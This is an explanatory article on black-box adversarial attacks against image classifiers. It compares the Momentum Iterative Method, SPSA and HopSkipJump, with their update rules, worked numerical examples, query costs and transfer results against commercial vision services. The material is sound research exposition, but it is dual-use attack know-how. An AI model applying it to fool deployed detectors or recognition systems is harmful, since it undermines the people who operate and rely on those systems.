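# Black-box adversarial attacks: the Momentum Iterative Method, HopSkipJump and SPSA compared

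## What each attack needs to know about its target

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers had demonstrated such attacks on linear spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradient methods to attack neural networks. Those 2013 methods required access to the model's internals, including its weights. An attacker does not have the weights of a model on somebody else's server, and an attack that works without them is called a black-box attack.

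The three black-box attacks use different information about the target, the model under attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) introduced the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) under the name MI-FGSM. MIM runs on a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns, in the hope that an input made to fool the surrogate will also fool the target, which is called transfer. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) turned simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992, into an attack that uses the numerical scores the target gives each possible answer. HopSkipJump, presented in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses only the target's final answer.

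### One picture, 150,528 numbers

A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, reaches an image classifier as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues ran their largest tests at this size, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class the classifier computes a logit, which can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k, where z_j is the logit of class j. Both logits and probabilities count as scores. The label is the class with the highest score, without the score.

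Suppose the picture shows a tabby cat, and the model computes a logit of 8.0 for "tabby", 6.5 for "lynx" and less for everything else. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, here 1.5. An adversarial example is a slightly altered version of the picture that a person still sees as a tabby but the model labels as something else, because the margin is negative. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary, at which the label changes. The logarithm of the ratio between the "tabby" and "lynx" probabilities is also 1.5, because the softmax denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other. An attacker who receives probabilities can therefore compute the margin as well as one who receives logits, apart from any rounding by the service.

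Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class: 0.20 when that probability is 0.82, and 2.30 when it is 0.10. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient guides these changes by giving, for each of the 150,528 input values, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.

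An attacker who has the model can compute the whole gradient with a single backward pass through the network. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient one input value at a time, using two queries per value, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered (a query is one input sent to the target, together with its answer). For an input with 150,528 values, that takes 301,056 queries per gradient, and the attack needs a new gradient at every step. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimate that such value-by-value methods need on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier.

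The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 12.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes both norms 1. The first change is much smaller under ℓ∞ but much larger under ℓ2, so a result under one norm does not convert into a result under the other.

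Even under the same norm, budgets differ considerably between papers. Uesato and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on ImageNet. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, uses 16/255. A success rate is the share of tested inputs that the target misclassifies within a stated budget and number of queries, so it means little without those two figures.

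An untargeted attack succeeds with any of the example classifier's 999 wrong labels, so it raises the loss for the true class. A targeted attack has to produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand, so it lowers the loss for that class. Targeted attacks are harder, and experimenters allow for this. Wang and colleagues, for example, give their attacks 10 steps in untargeted tests and 300 in targeted ones.

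### From full access to none

Full access is also called white-box access. NIST uses the term for an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the training settings), and says the main reason to study such a strong attacker is to test the system under worst-case conditions. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, for instance the architecture but not the weights.

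When a black-box attacker can query the target, much depends on what the target returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, distinguishes targets that return scores for all classes, scores for the top k classes, or only a label. An attacker might see all the scores when there are few classes, or when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights but allows unlimited queries. Commercial services more often return a short list. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, it returned confidence scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. A face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "no match" returns only a label.

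A short list of top scores can be enough to compute the margin. An untargeted attacker needs the true class's score and the highest other score, which are the first two entries until the label flips. A targeted attack is harder because the chosen class will seldom be among the top few for the original picture. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a picture of the chosen class and gradually blending in the original, so that the chosen class always stayed on the list.

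Their experiments also measured how many more queries an attack needs when it gets less information. They made targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with the scores of all classes, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The success rate fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.6% and then 90%, although the last figure comes from 100 pictures and the others from 1,000. Clarifai, another image-recognition company, charged about $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so the median attack would have cost less than $30 with all scores and about $6,500 with only labels.

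The label-only figure is now out of date. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to need fewer queries and capped their experiments at 25,000 per image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks still usually need up to tens of thousands of queries, all very similar to one another.

Some attackers cannot query the target at all, so they learn whether an example works only by using it. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who has to get past a victim's detector without being able to test against it first. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) states the condition for transfer attacks as full access to one or more surrogates and no queries to the target while the attacker makes the example.

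### What else the attacker may hold

An attacker who cannot query the target needs knowledge from another source, and an attack described as having "no access to the target" may still rely on a good deal of it. Suya and colleagues sort this knowledge by how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely) and by whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They also count pretrained models. An attacker who downloads a classifier trained on ImageNet benefits from ImageNet without having any of its images.

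The survey therefore places attacks that stabilize the surrogate's gradient, such as MIM, under complete overlap, because the standard experiment trains the surrogate and target on the same data. Without this overlap, success can fall considerably. A model that a hospital trained on its own private scans would probably be harder for MIM to fool than the ImageNet results suggest.

An attacker who can query the target but has no surrogate model can train one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a very small set of inputs, such as ten pictures of each handwritten digit. They trained a surrogate on the target's labels for these inputs, generated new inputs in the directions in which the surrogate's output changed fastest, and repeated the cycle. The method needs only labels, although Dong and colleagues mistakenly say it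 requires the target's full confidences. They also raise a more serious objection, that the method takes a tremendous number of queries on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, tried to attack classifiers without queries, a pretrained model or a large dataset. For each picture they attacked, they trained a small network to reconstruct images, using at most 20 pictures from two classes. The resulting examples transferred to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, sometimes about as well as examples from a pretrained surrogate. However, they allowed larger perturbations, 0.08 and 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, than the 0.063 (16/255) allowed in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

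### The three attacks side by side

| Attack | Access to the target | Queries | What the attacker must hold locally | What the attack optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | None | None while making the example | One or more surrogates with full gradients; the original input and its true label | The surrogate's loss, as high as possible within a fixed budget ε |
| SPSA | Scores, at least for the true class and its strongest rival | Two per random direction; up to about 1.6 million per picture at the original settings | The original input and its true label | The target's margin, as low as possible within a fixed budget ε |
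| HopSkipJump | Labels only | At most 25,000 per picture in the original tests | The original input and a starting input that the target already misclassifies | The distance to the original, as small as possible while the input stays misclassified |

(The entries for SPSA and HopSkipJump describe the untargeted versions. For a targeted attack, SPSA needs the chosen class's score, and HopSkipJump needs a starting input with the chosen label.)

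MIM needs the most detailed information of the three, a full gradient, but it takes that gradient from the surrogate, which it attacks as an ordinary white-box model. MIM never checks the result against the target, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks, like known black-box attacks in general, come with no guarantee of success.

The last column affects how to read the results. MIM and SPSA start at or near the original picture and never go further from it than ε. When they fail, the attacker has a picture within ε of the original that the target still classifies correctly. HopSkipJump starts far from the original and moves towards it. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues mix the original with random noise and increase the share of noise until the label changes; for a targeted one, they start from any picture of the chosen class. The Boundary Attack, the forerunner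 of HopSkipJump, likewise requires just one misclassified starting point, "however large" the perturbation (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*).

If the queries run out early, HopSkipJump still leaves an adversarial example, though perhaps one too noisy to pass for the original. Its performance is naturally measured by the distance between the two. To get a success rate comparable with those of MIM and SPSA, the evaluator has to choose a maximum distance ε and count the examples that fall within it, as Chen and colleagues do in some of their tests.

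The names of the categories are less settled than the table may suggest. Chen and colleagues call attacks that work from labels "decision-based", and they count transfer as a widely studied type of decision-based attack. This makes some sense, because the substitute-training method of Papernot and colleagues uses only the target's labels. But Brendel and colleagues, who named the decision-based category, had already listed transfer separately, as do later surveys, including *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) and the one by Wang and colleagues. The meaning of "black-box" also varies. Ilyas and colleagues use it for settings where queries return every class's probability. Li and colleagues reserve it for attackers who can query, so they call their own setting "no-box". Only the broader sense, in which the attacker may have scores, labels or no answers, fits MIM, SPSA and HopSkipJump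 alike.

Unlike the other two attacks, SPSA came into this field as a way to test defences whose weights were fully available. Uesato and colleagues, who ran published defences on their own machines, described their task as finding an "untargeted, white-box" perturbation. They used SPSA where a defence had made the gradient useless, for instance by passing each picture through JPEG compression, which has no usable derivative. They chose their settings for reliability, not to save queries, and used 8,192 random directions per step for up to 100 steps. At two queries per direction, each step takes 16,384 queries. Many of their attacks finished in fewer than ten steps, but even nine steps take 147,456 queries. *Contract And Conquer* now lists their paper among the score-based black-box attacks, which correctly describes the information SPSA uses. An outsider who pays for each query would have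 to use far fewer directions per step, as Uesato and colleagues suggest for such cases.

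## The Momentum Iterative Method and why its examples transfer

MIM extends the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015. FGSM computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss once. It then moves every input value by the whole budget ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its true label, J the loss and ∇J the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. If the loss were linear around the picture, no attack with the same ℓ∞ budget could raise it more. A change δ raises a linear loss by the sum of ∇J_i · δ_i over all input values i. Each δ_i can be at most ε in size, so the sum is greatest when every value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, however small that entry is.

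A neural network's loss is not linear over such distances, so the gradient at the original picture becomes inaccurate as the picture changes. Even with the model's own gradient and a budget of 16/255, Dong and colleagues fooled the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with FGSM only 72.3% of the time. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already proposed an iterative version, I-FGSM, which splits the budget into T steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient before each one. With ten steps, it fooled Inception v3 every time. But its examples transferred less well, fooling a second classifier, Inception v4, 22.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. MIM is meant to keep the iterative attack's strength without this loss of transfer.

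### The momentum update

MIM keeps a vector g, with one entry per input value, in which it accumulates the gradients it has seen. The vector starts at zero. Each step updates g and then moves the picture:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇J(x(t), y) / ‖∇J(x(t), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1))

The ℓ1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous g each step keeps. As in I-FGSM, α is ε/T, so the total change after T steps cannot exceed ε.

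An input with only two values shows the effect. Let α be 2 and T be 3, so that ε is 6, and suppose the surrogate returns the gradients (3, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 1). In a real attack the second and third gradients would depend on where the earlier steps had led; here both methods receive the same three. With μ = 1, the steps are:

| Step | Gradient | Gradient ÷ its ℓ1 norm | Accumulated g | Change so far, MIM | Change so far, I-FGSM |
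|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (4, −1) | (0.80, −0.20) | (1.55, 0.05) | (4, 4) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (2.30, 0.30) | (6, 6) | (6, 2) |

The second gradient has the opposite sign for the second input value. I-FGSM therefore lowers the value, undoing its earlier increase, while in MIM the accumulated 0.25 outweighs the new −0.20 and the value keeps rising.

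Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the sum. Dong and colleagues added this step because the size of the gradient varied between iterations, and they note that any other norm would also work. Suppose the second gradient were ten times larger, (40, −10). Normalisation would still give (0.80, −0.20), so the result would not change. Without normalisation, g would become (43, −9) and then (46, −8), and MIM would end at (6, −2). The second value would be negative even though two of the three gradients were positive in that component.

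With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM. With μ between 0 and 1, older gradients count for less than recent ones. At μ = 1 all past gradients have equal weight, and above 1 older gradients count for more. In the example, any μ above 0.8 keeps the second value moving in the same direction despite the contrary gradient, while μ = 0.5 gives the same result as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, making adversarial examples on Inception v3 and testing them on three other classifiers. Success against all three rose until about μ = 1 and then fell.

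Taking the sign of g discards the size of each entry. After the second step g is (1.55, 0.05), and both input values move by 2 although one entry is 31 times the other. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each value separately, so moving one value leaves the others just as much room to move. Under an ℓ2 budget all the values share one limit, so Dong and colleagues step along g itself, divided by its ℓ2 norm.

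Optimisation theory gives less support to taking the sign. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, identify MIM's first line as heavy-ball momentum, a standard method from 1964, but point out that steps along the sign of a gradient fail to converge even on some simple convex problems. Taking the sign divides each entry of g by its absolute value. Their replacement, AdaMI, instead divides each entry by the square root of a running average of its past squares, and they prove that it converges on convex problems. The proof does not cover real surrogates, because a network's loss is not convex, and a higher loss on the surrogate may not help against the target anyway. AdaMSI-FGM, an earlier attack that dropped the sign for the same reason, averaged 39.9% over 13 models and defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues,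 hardly more than MIM's 38.3%.

Tao and colleagues also object that the attacker has to fix the number of steps in advance, because α is ε/T. An attacker who stops a ten-step attack after five steps has used at most half the budget, and switching to a twenty-step attack means starting again from the original picture.

### Several surrogates, and targeted attacks

An example that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. To attack K surrogates together, Dong and colleagues average their logits:

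l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x)

The weights w are non-negative and add up to one. Softmax and cross-entropy then turn the averaged logits into a single loss, and MIM proceeds as before. An attacker could also average the surrogates' probabilities or their losses. Dong and colleagues compared the three options by holding out each of four classifiers in turn and attacking the other three. Averaging logits had the highest success rate every time. With Inception v3 held out, it succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses.

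They attribute this to the finer detail that logits contain. A further reason may be that averaging losses gives little weight to surrogates the attack has not yet fooled. Suppose there are two surrogates and two classes, and the true class has a logit margin of 6 on the first surrogate, which still classifies the input correctly, and −2 on the second, which is already fooled. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin has a magnitude of one minus the true class's probability, which is 0.0025 for the first surrogate and 0.88 for the second. Averaging the losses therefore gives the second surrogate about 350 times as much weight as the first. Averaging the logits instead gives a combined margin of 2, to which both surrogates contribute equally.

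Dong and colleagues used MIM on ensembles of this kind to win the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017. Their untargeted entry averaged eight classifiers, four of which had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on adversarial examples generated during training.

For a targeted attack, MIM accumulates the gradient of J(x, y*), the loss for the chosen label y*, and subtracts the step: x(t+1) = x(t) − α · sign(g(t+1)). Equation 11 in the paper, which defines the accumulated gradient, is missing the gradient symbol in the numerator. The symbol should be restored in an implementation, because the formula as printed would add a single number, the loss, to every entry of g. Targeted examples transfer poorly. With six surrogates and a budget of 48/255, the held-out model gave the chosen label in 11% to 18% of cases when undefended and in under 1% when adversarially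 trained.

### Overfitting the surrogate

The usual explanation for transfer is that separately trained classifiers learn similar, though not identical, decision boundaries around the same picture. Dong and colleagues suppose that each model also has small holes near a picture where it goes wrong and other models do not. I-FGSM always follows the latest gradient, so it easily ends up in one of these holes, at a local maximum of the surrogate's loss that the target does not share.

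Making an adversarial example can be compared to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and the unseen target as the test data. FGSM underfits because one step cannot follow a curved loss, while I-FGSM overfits to the surrogates. Momentum and additional surrogates should then improve transfer for the same reason that momentum and more data often help a trained model generalise.

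As evidence, "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports the cosine similarity between successive steps, the changes made to the picture, averaged over 1,000 images. The similarity is 1 when two steps point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. MIM's steps were more closely aligned than those of I-FGSM. This is weak support, since momentum aligns successive steps by construction. In the two-value example, MIM's three steps are identical, with a similarity of 1, while each I-FGSM step is at right angles to the one before, even though the example has no second model to transfer to.

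Better evidence comes from an attack that steadies the gradient without using gradients from earlier steps. Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, average the gradient over 12 copies of the picture, each randomly padded and then resized. The gradients were more similar from step to step than in I-FGSM, and transfer from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2 rose from 21.9% to 53.8%, a little above MIM's 47.9%. Stability and transfer therefore rise together even when the stability comes from something other than MIM's momentum, although the varied copies may also help in other ways.

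Dong and colleagues also varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10. Against other models, I-FGSM's success gradually fell as iterations increased, while MIM's stayed high. They took this as proof of overfitting, but they always set the step size α to ε/T, so attacks with more iterations also took smaller steps.

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) kept the step size fixed and increased the number of iterations. I-FGSM transferred better as iterations increased, until it overtook FGSM and then levelled off. They attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to too few iterations, whereas overfitting would predict that more iterations make it worse. The two-value example shows how this can happen. When α is ε/T, an input value reaches the limit only if all T steps move it in the same direction. If I-FGSM kept taking steps of 2, cycling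 through the same three gradients and clipping at 6, the second value would reach the limit at the seventh step. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) also reports that steps larger than ε/T improve several momentum attacks, though the best settings vary by attack.

### Larger changes

Dong and colleagues briefly offered a second explanation: steadier directions increase the ℓ2 norm of the change, which may itself help transfer. In the example, both attacks have an ℓ∞ norm of 6, but the ℓ2 norm is 8.5 for MIM and 6.3 for I-FGSM.

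Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* by measuring the root-mean-square change per input value (the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values). Under a limit of 16 brightness steps, the change was about 7 for PGD (I-FGSM with a random start and clipping) and about 12 for PGD with momentum. FGSM comes close to 16 because it pushes every value to the limit.

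They then ran seven optimisers on four surrogates and tested the results on nine other models. When they stopped every attack at the same surrogate loss, plain gradient descent made larger changes and transferred better than gradient descent with momentum. Momentum lost its usual advantage, presumably because it reached the required loss sooner and stopped while the change was still small. When they added a reward for larger changes, transfer improved in every case. When they stopped each attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, almost all the optimisers transferred equally well.

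This last result covers only a narrow case. At a root-mean-square change of 15 out of a possible 16, the mean squared change is 88% of its maximum, so nearly every value is close to its limit and the attacks can differ in little except the signs of their changes. Optimisers that perform equally well there might still perform differently at a root-mean-square change of 8.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports a similar pattern for nine attacks, not including MIM, on four commercial image-recognition services. Success had a correlation above 0.8 with the ℓ2 norm of the change, but at most 0.41 with its ℓ∞ norm. The study includes an attack that uses no gradient. It randomly raises or lowers every value by 0.1, and tries up to 1,000 random draws until the surrogate makes an error. The resulting examples fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Amazon's 16.5%, more often than many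 gradient attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget.

Size cannot fully explain transfer, because FGSM makes the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ budget allows and other attacks still transfer better. Zhang and colleagues observe that I-FGSM overtakes FGSM given enough iterations. MIM does so in ten iterations. In the original tests from Inception v3 to Inception v4, it succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. The most likely explanation is that the repeated gradients give MIM a better direction than FGSM's, while momentum keeps its steps from cancelling, so the total change is much larger than I-FGSM's. If so, comparing MIM with I-FGSM at equal ε mixes the effects of direction and size, and an evaluator who wants to separate them has to report the ℓ2 norm as well.

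### What else makes a change transfer

Two other lines of work examine properties of the change to the input other than its size. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) treat the altered input values as players in a cooperative game whose reward is the fall in the margin. The interaction between two values is what they contribute together, minus what each contributes when the other stays unaltered. It is large when, for instance, two altered pixels form part of an edge that has no effect unless both are present. Wang, Ren and colleagues hypothesize that changes relying on such interactions exploit peculiarities of the surrogate and so transfer badly.

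In experiments between ResNet and DenseNet classifiers, changes with larger average interactions did transfer less well. Wang, Ren and colleagues stopped every attack at the same ℓ2 norm, so size cannot explain the correlation. They also prove that many-step attacks produce larger interactions than one-step attacks and that momentum reduces them. But the proof about momentum applies to a modified MIM that uses a moving average of the raw gradients, without the normalisation or the sign. They modified the method because the original produces changes of a different size, which would have made the comparison unfair. The proof therefore does not cover the original MIM, and it leaves out the difference in size, which is what the rival explanation is about.

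A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), extends the first theorem to an attack with infinitely many, infinitely small steps and again interprets the larger interactions as overfitting. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that I-FGSM transfers better the longer it runs. The idea also has not led to a clearly stronger attack. In the 2026 benchmark, the attack that penalises interactions did about as well as MIM.

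Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, noticed that many adversarial changes stop fooling even the surrogate when shifted a few pixels relative to the picture. A classifier still recognises a picture that has moved slightly, so a change that depends on exact pixel positions probably fits one model too closely. They define local invariance as the share of shifts, up to k pixels in each direction, after which the change still fools the surrogate. Attacks that scored higher on this measure generally transferred better.

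They also intervened on it by averaging MIM's gradient over randomly shifted copies of the change. Transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50 rose from 34.1% to 43.8%, and transfer also rose for every other pair of models they tried with MIM. This supports a form of the overfitting account, although they held only the ℓ∞ norm fixed, and averaging over shifted copies might also have increased the ℓ2 norm.

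Transfer is not guaranteed, and none of these accounts gives a lower bound on how often an example made on one model will fool another. In the original tests, examples made on a single surrogate fooled the most resistant adversarially trained model less than 16% of the time. Transfer can also be weak between undefended models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examines image networks that researchers use to predict brain activity. Small ℓ∞ changes of up to 3/255 strongly affected the network they were made for but generally did not transfer to the others. Transfer was weakest among the networks without robust training.

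### Variants of the update

Most successors to MIM keep its two lines and change only the gradient used in the first. The Nesterov variant, NI-FGSM, computes the gradient at x(t) + α · μ · g(t), a point further along the accumulated direction, so that the attack can correct its course before getting there. The scale of g matters here because its absolute entries add up to at most t after t steps. On an image of 150,528 values, this would make the look-ahead far too small to have an effect. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum makes the look-ahead 150,528 times longer. MIM itself behaves the same either way, because the sign doesn't depend on the overall scale of g.

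Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, found that looking ahead along the previous step's gradient worked better on undefended models than looking ahead along the accumulated direction. Their main method, EMI-FGSM, samples 11 points on a line that runs through the current picture in the direction of the previous average gradient, with points on both sides of the picture. It averages the gradients at these points, normalises the average and adds it to g.

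Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) adds a correction v to the current gradient before normalising the sum. To obtain v, the attack samples random neighbours of the previous step's picture, averages their gradients and subtracts the gradient at that picture. Despite the name, v is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. It moves the update towards the average gradient of the surrounding region and away from the gradient at a single point.

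Later attacks pursue the same idea by searching for flat maxima, where the surrogate's loss stays high even if the picture changes a little. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the 2026 benchmark, does this and averaged 77.5%, about twice MIM's figure. FGSM makes the largest ℓ2 change the budget allows but averaged only 30.3%, further evidence that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

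Some variants also compute more gradients than MIM. Over ten steps, MIM and NI-FGSM compute 10 gradients per picture, EMI-FGSM computes 110, and VMI-FGSM, with the usual 20 neighbours, computes 210. The benchmark gives every attack the same number of steps, so its averages of 38.3% for MIM, 40.0% for NI-FGSM, 54.7% for EMI-FGSM and 52.7% for VMI-FGSM compare attacks that use very different amounts of computation.

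## SPSA and estimating a gradient from scores

SPSA estimates the gradient of the target model's margin from the target's scores. MIM computes its gradient on a surrogate model, and the target's gradient may point in a different direction.

SPSA is much older than the attack. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) deals with functions that an engineer can measure, with some noise, but cannot differentiate. To estimate a gradient, the classical approach (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1952) changes one variable at a time and takes two measurements for each. SPSA changes all the variables at once, each randomly up or down, and takes only two measurements however many variables there are. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes using it to time a city's traffic signals,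 where each measurement means letting traffic run on new timings. Adjusting all the signals together takes several months, instead of the years or decades it would take to adjust them one at a time.

In the attack by Uesato and colleagues, the variables are the input values and the function to minimise is the margin.

### One step of the attack

Let f(x) be the margin at a picture x with D input values. The attack starts at a random point within the budget ε of the original picture and repeats these operations:

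1. Draw n vectors v, each with D entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each v, query the target at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small fixed number, and compute the margin at both points.
3. Turn each difference into an estimate of the gradient: g = [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δ) · v⁻¹, where v⁻¹ contains the reciprocals of the entries of v.
4. Average the n estimates and move x against the average, by a step size α times its length.
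5. Project x back into the budget: any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the limit.

The reciprocal changes nothing here, because 1/1 = 1 and 1/(−1) = −1, so v⁻¹ = v. It appears in the formula because Spall allows other distributions, as long as the average of 1/|v_j| is finite for every entry. The normal and uniform distributions fail this condition because they can produce entries very close to zero, and dividing by such an entry gives a very large estimate.

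Take an input with two values, a margin of 0.05 and a gradient of (3, −1), which the attacker does not know. With δ = 0.01, two vectors give:

| v | Margin at x + δv | Margin at x − δv | Difference ÷ 2δ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The two estimates are each wrong, but they average to the true gradient, (3, −1), after four queries. With α = 0.01 the step is (−0.03, 0.01), and a budget of 0.02 cuts it to (−0.02, 0.01). The margin falls by 0.07 to −0.02, so the target now misclassifies the input.

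The example uses a lucky draw. Half the time, two random vectors would be equal or opposite, and the second pair of queries would add nothing. The estimate would then stay at (2, 2), whose second value has the wrong sign, but a small step against it would still lower the margin because the gain from the first value outweighs the loss from the second. On a linear score, a step against a single estimate never raises the margin, because the inner product of the estimate with the true gradient is (∇f · v)², which cannot be negative.

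Uesato and colleagues replaced the plain step with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and moves each value by roughly a fixed amount, the learning rate. They set both the learning rate and δ to 0.01, and stopped early once the margin fell below −5. They do not state whether 0.01 refers to values from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, but only the first makes sense. On the 0–255 scale, even the full 100 steps would move a value by about one brightness level, and some of their tests allowed eight. On the 0–1 scale, δ is 2.55 brightness levels, more than the budget of 2 they allowed on ImageNet. The queries therefore go outside the budget, which is legitimate because the budget limits only the final picture.

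### The cost in queries

Using four queries for two values saves nothing, because changing one value at a time would also take four. SPSA needs far fewer queries only when n is much smaller than D, and the estimate is then rough. The size of the error can be calculated for a score that is linear around the picture and free of noise.

For such a score, the difference divided by 2δ is exactly ∇f · v, and entry j of a single estimate is

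v_j · (∇f · v) = ∇f_j + Σ ∇f_k · v_j · v_k, summed over all k other than j.

The first term is the entry the attacker wants. In the second, each product v_j · v_k is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the sum averages zero over many draws, but in any one draw it mixes in the gradients of all the other input values. Its mean square is ‖∇f‖² − ∇f_j², where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. Added up over all D entries, that comes to (D − 1) · ‖∇f‖². Averaging n independent estimates divides this error by n. The averaged estimate therefore has a mean squared length of ‖∇f‖² · (1 + (D − 1)/n), while its mean inner product with the true gradient is ‖∇f‖². Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the approximate cosine of the angle between them:

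cosine ≈ √(n / (n + D − 1))

The table lists cosines calculated with the formula for an ImageNet picture and for one from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. The cosines were not measured or taken from a published source.

| Input | D | Directions per step (n) | Queries per step | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 256 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.16 |
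| ImageNet, n as in Uesato and colleagues | 150,528 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.23 |

On a linear score, a step along an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is 0.16 lowers the margin 16% as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length along the gradient itself. The estimate uses 8,192 queries, under 3% of the 301,056 needed to estimate the full gradient one input value at a time. The cosine grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so doubling it takes about four times as many.

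A rough gradient can be enough to fool a classifier. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) computed the true gradient for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, kept the signs of a randomly chosen 20% of its entries and set the rest at random. After a single FGSM step along these signs, with ε = 0.05, the classifier got more than 60% of the pictures wrong. If the loss were linear, such a step would raise it, on average, by 20% as much as a step along the correct signs. But 0.05 is a large ε, more than six times the 2/255 that Uesato and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests.

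Taking more steps helps because the error points in a new random direction each time, while the useful part of the estimate adds up. Spall illustrates this with a neural network of 412 weights that controls a wastewater plant. After 80 steps, SPSA with one random vector per step was about as accurate as changing one weight at a time, but it used 160 measurements instead of 65,920. The theory behind this reduction applies in the limit of very many measurements, so it does not guarantee an attacker the same ratio after 100 steps.

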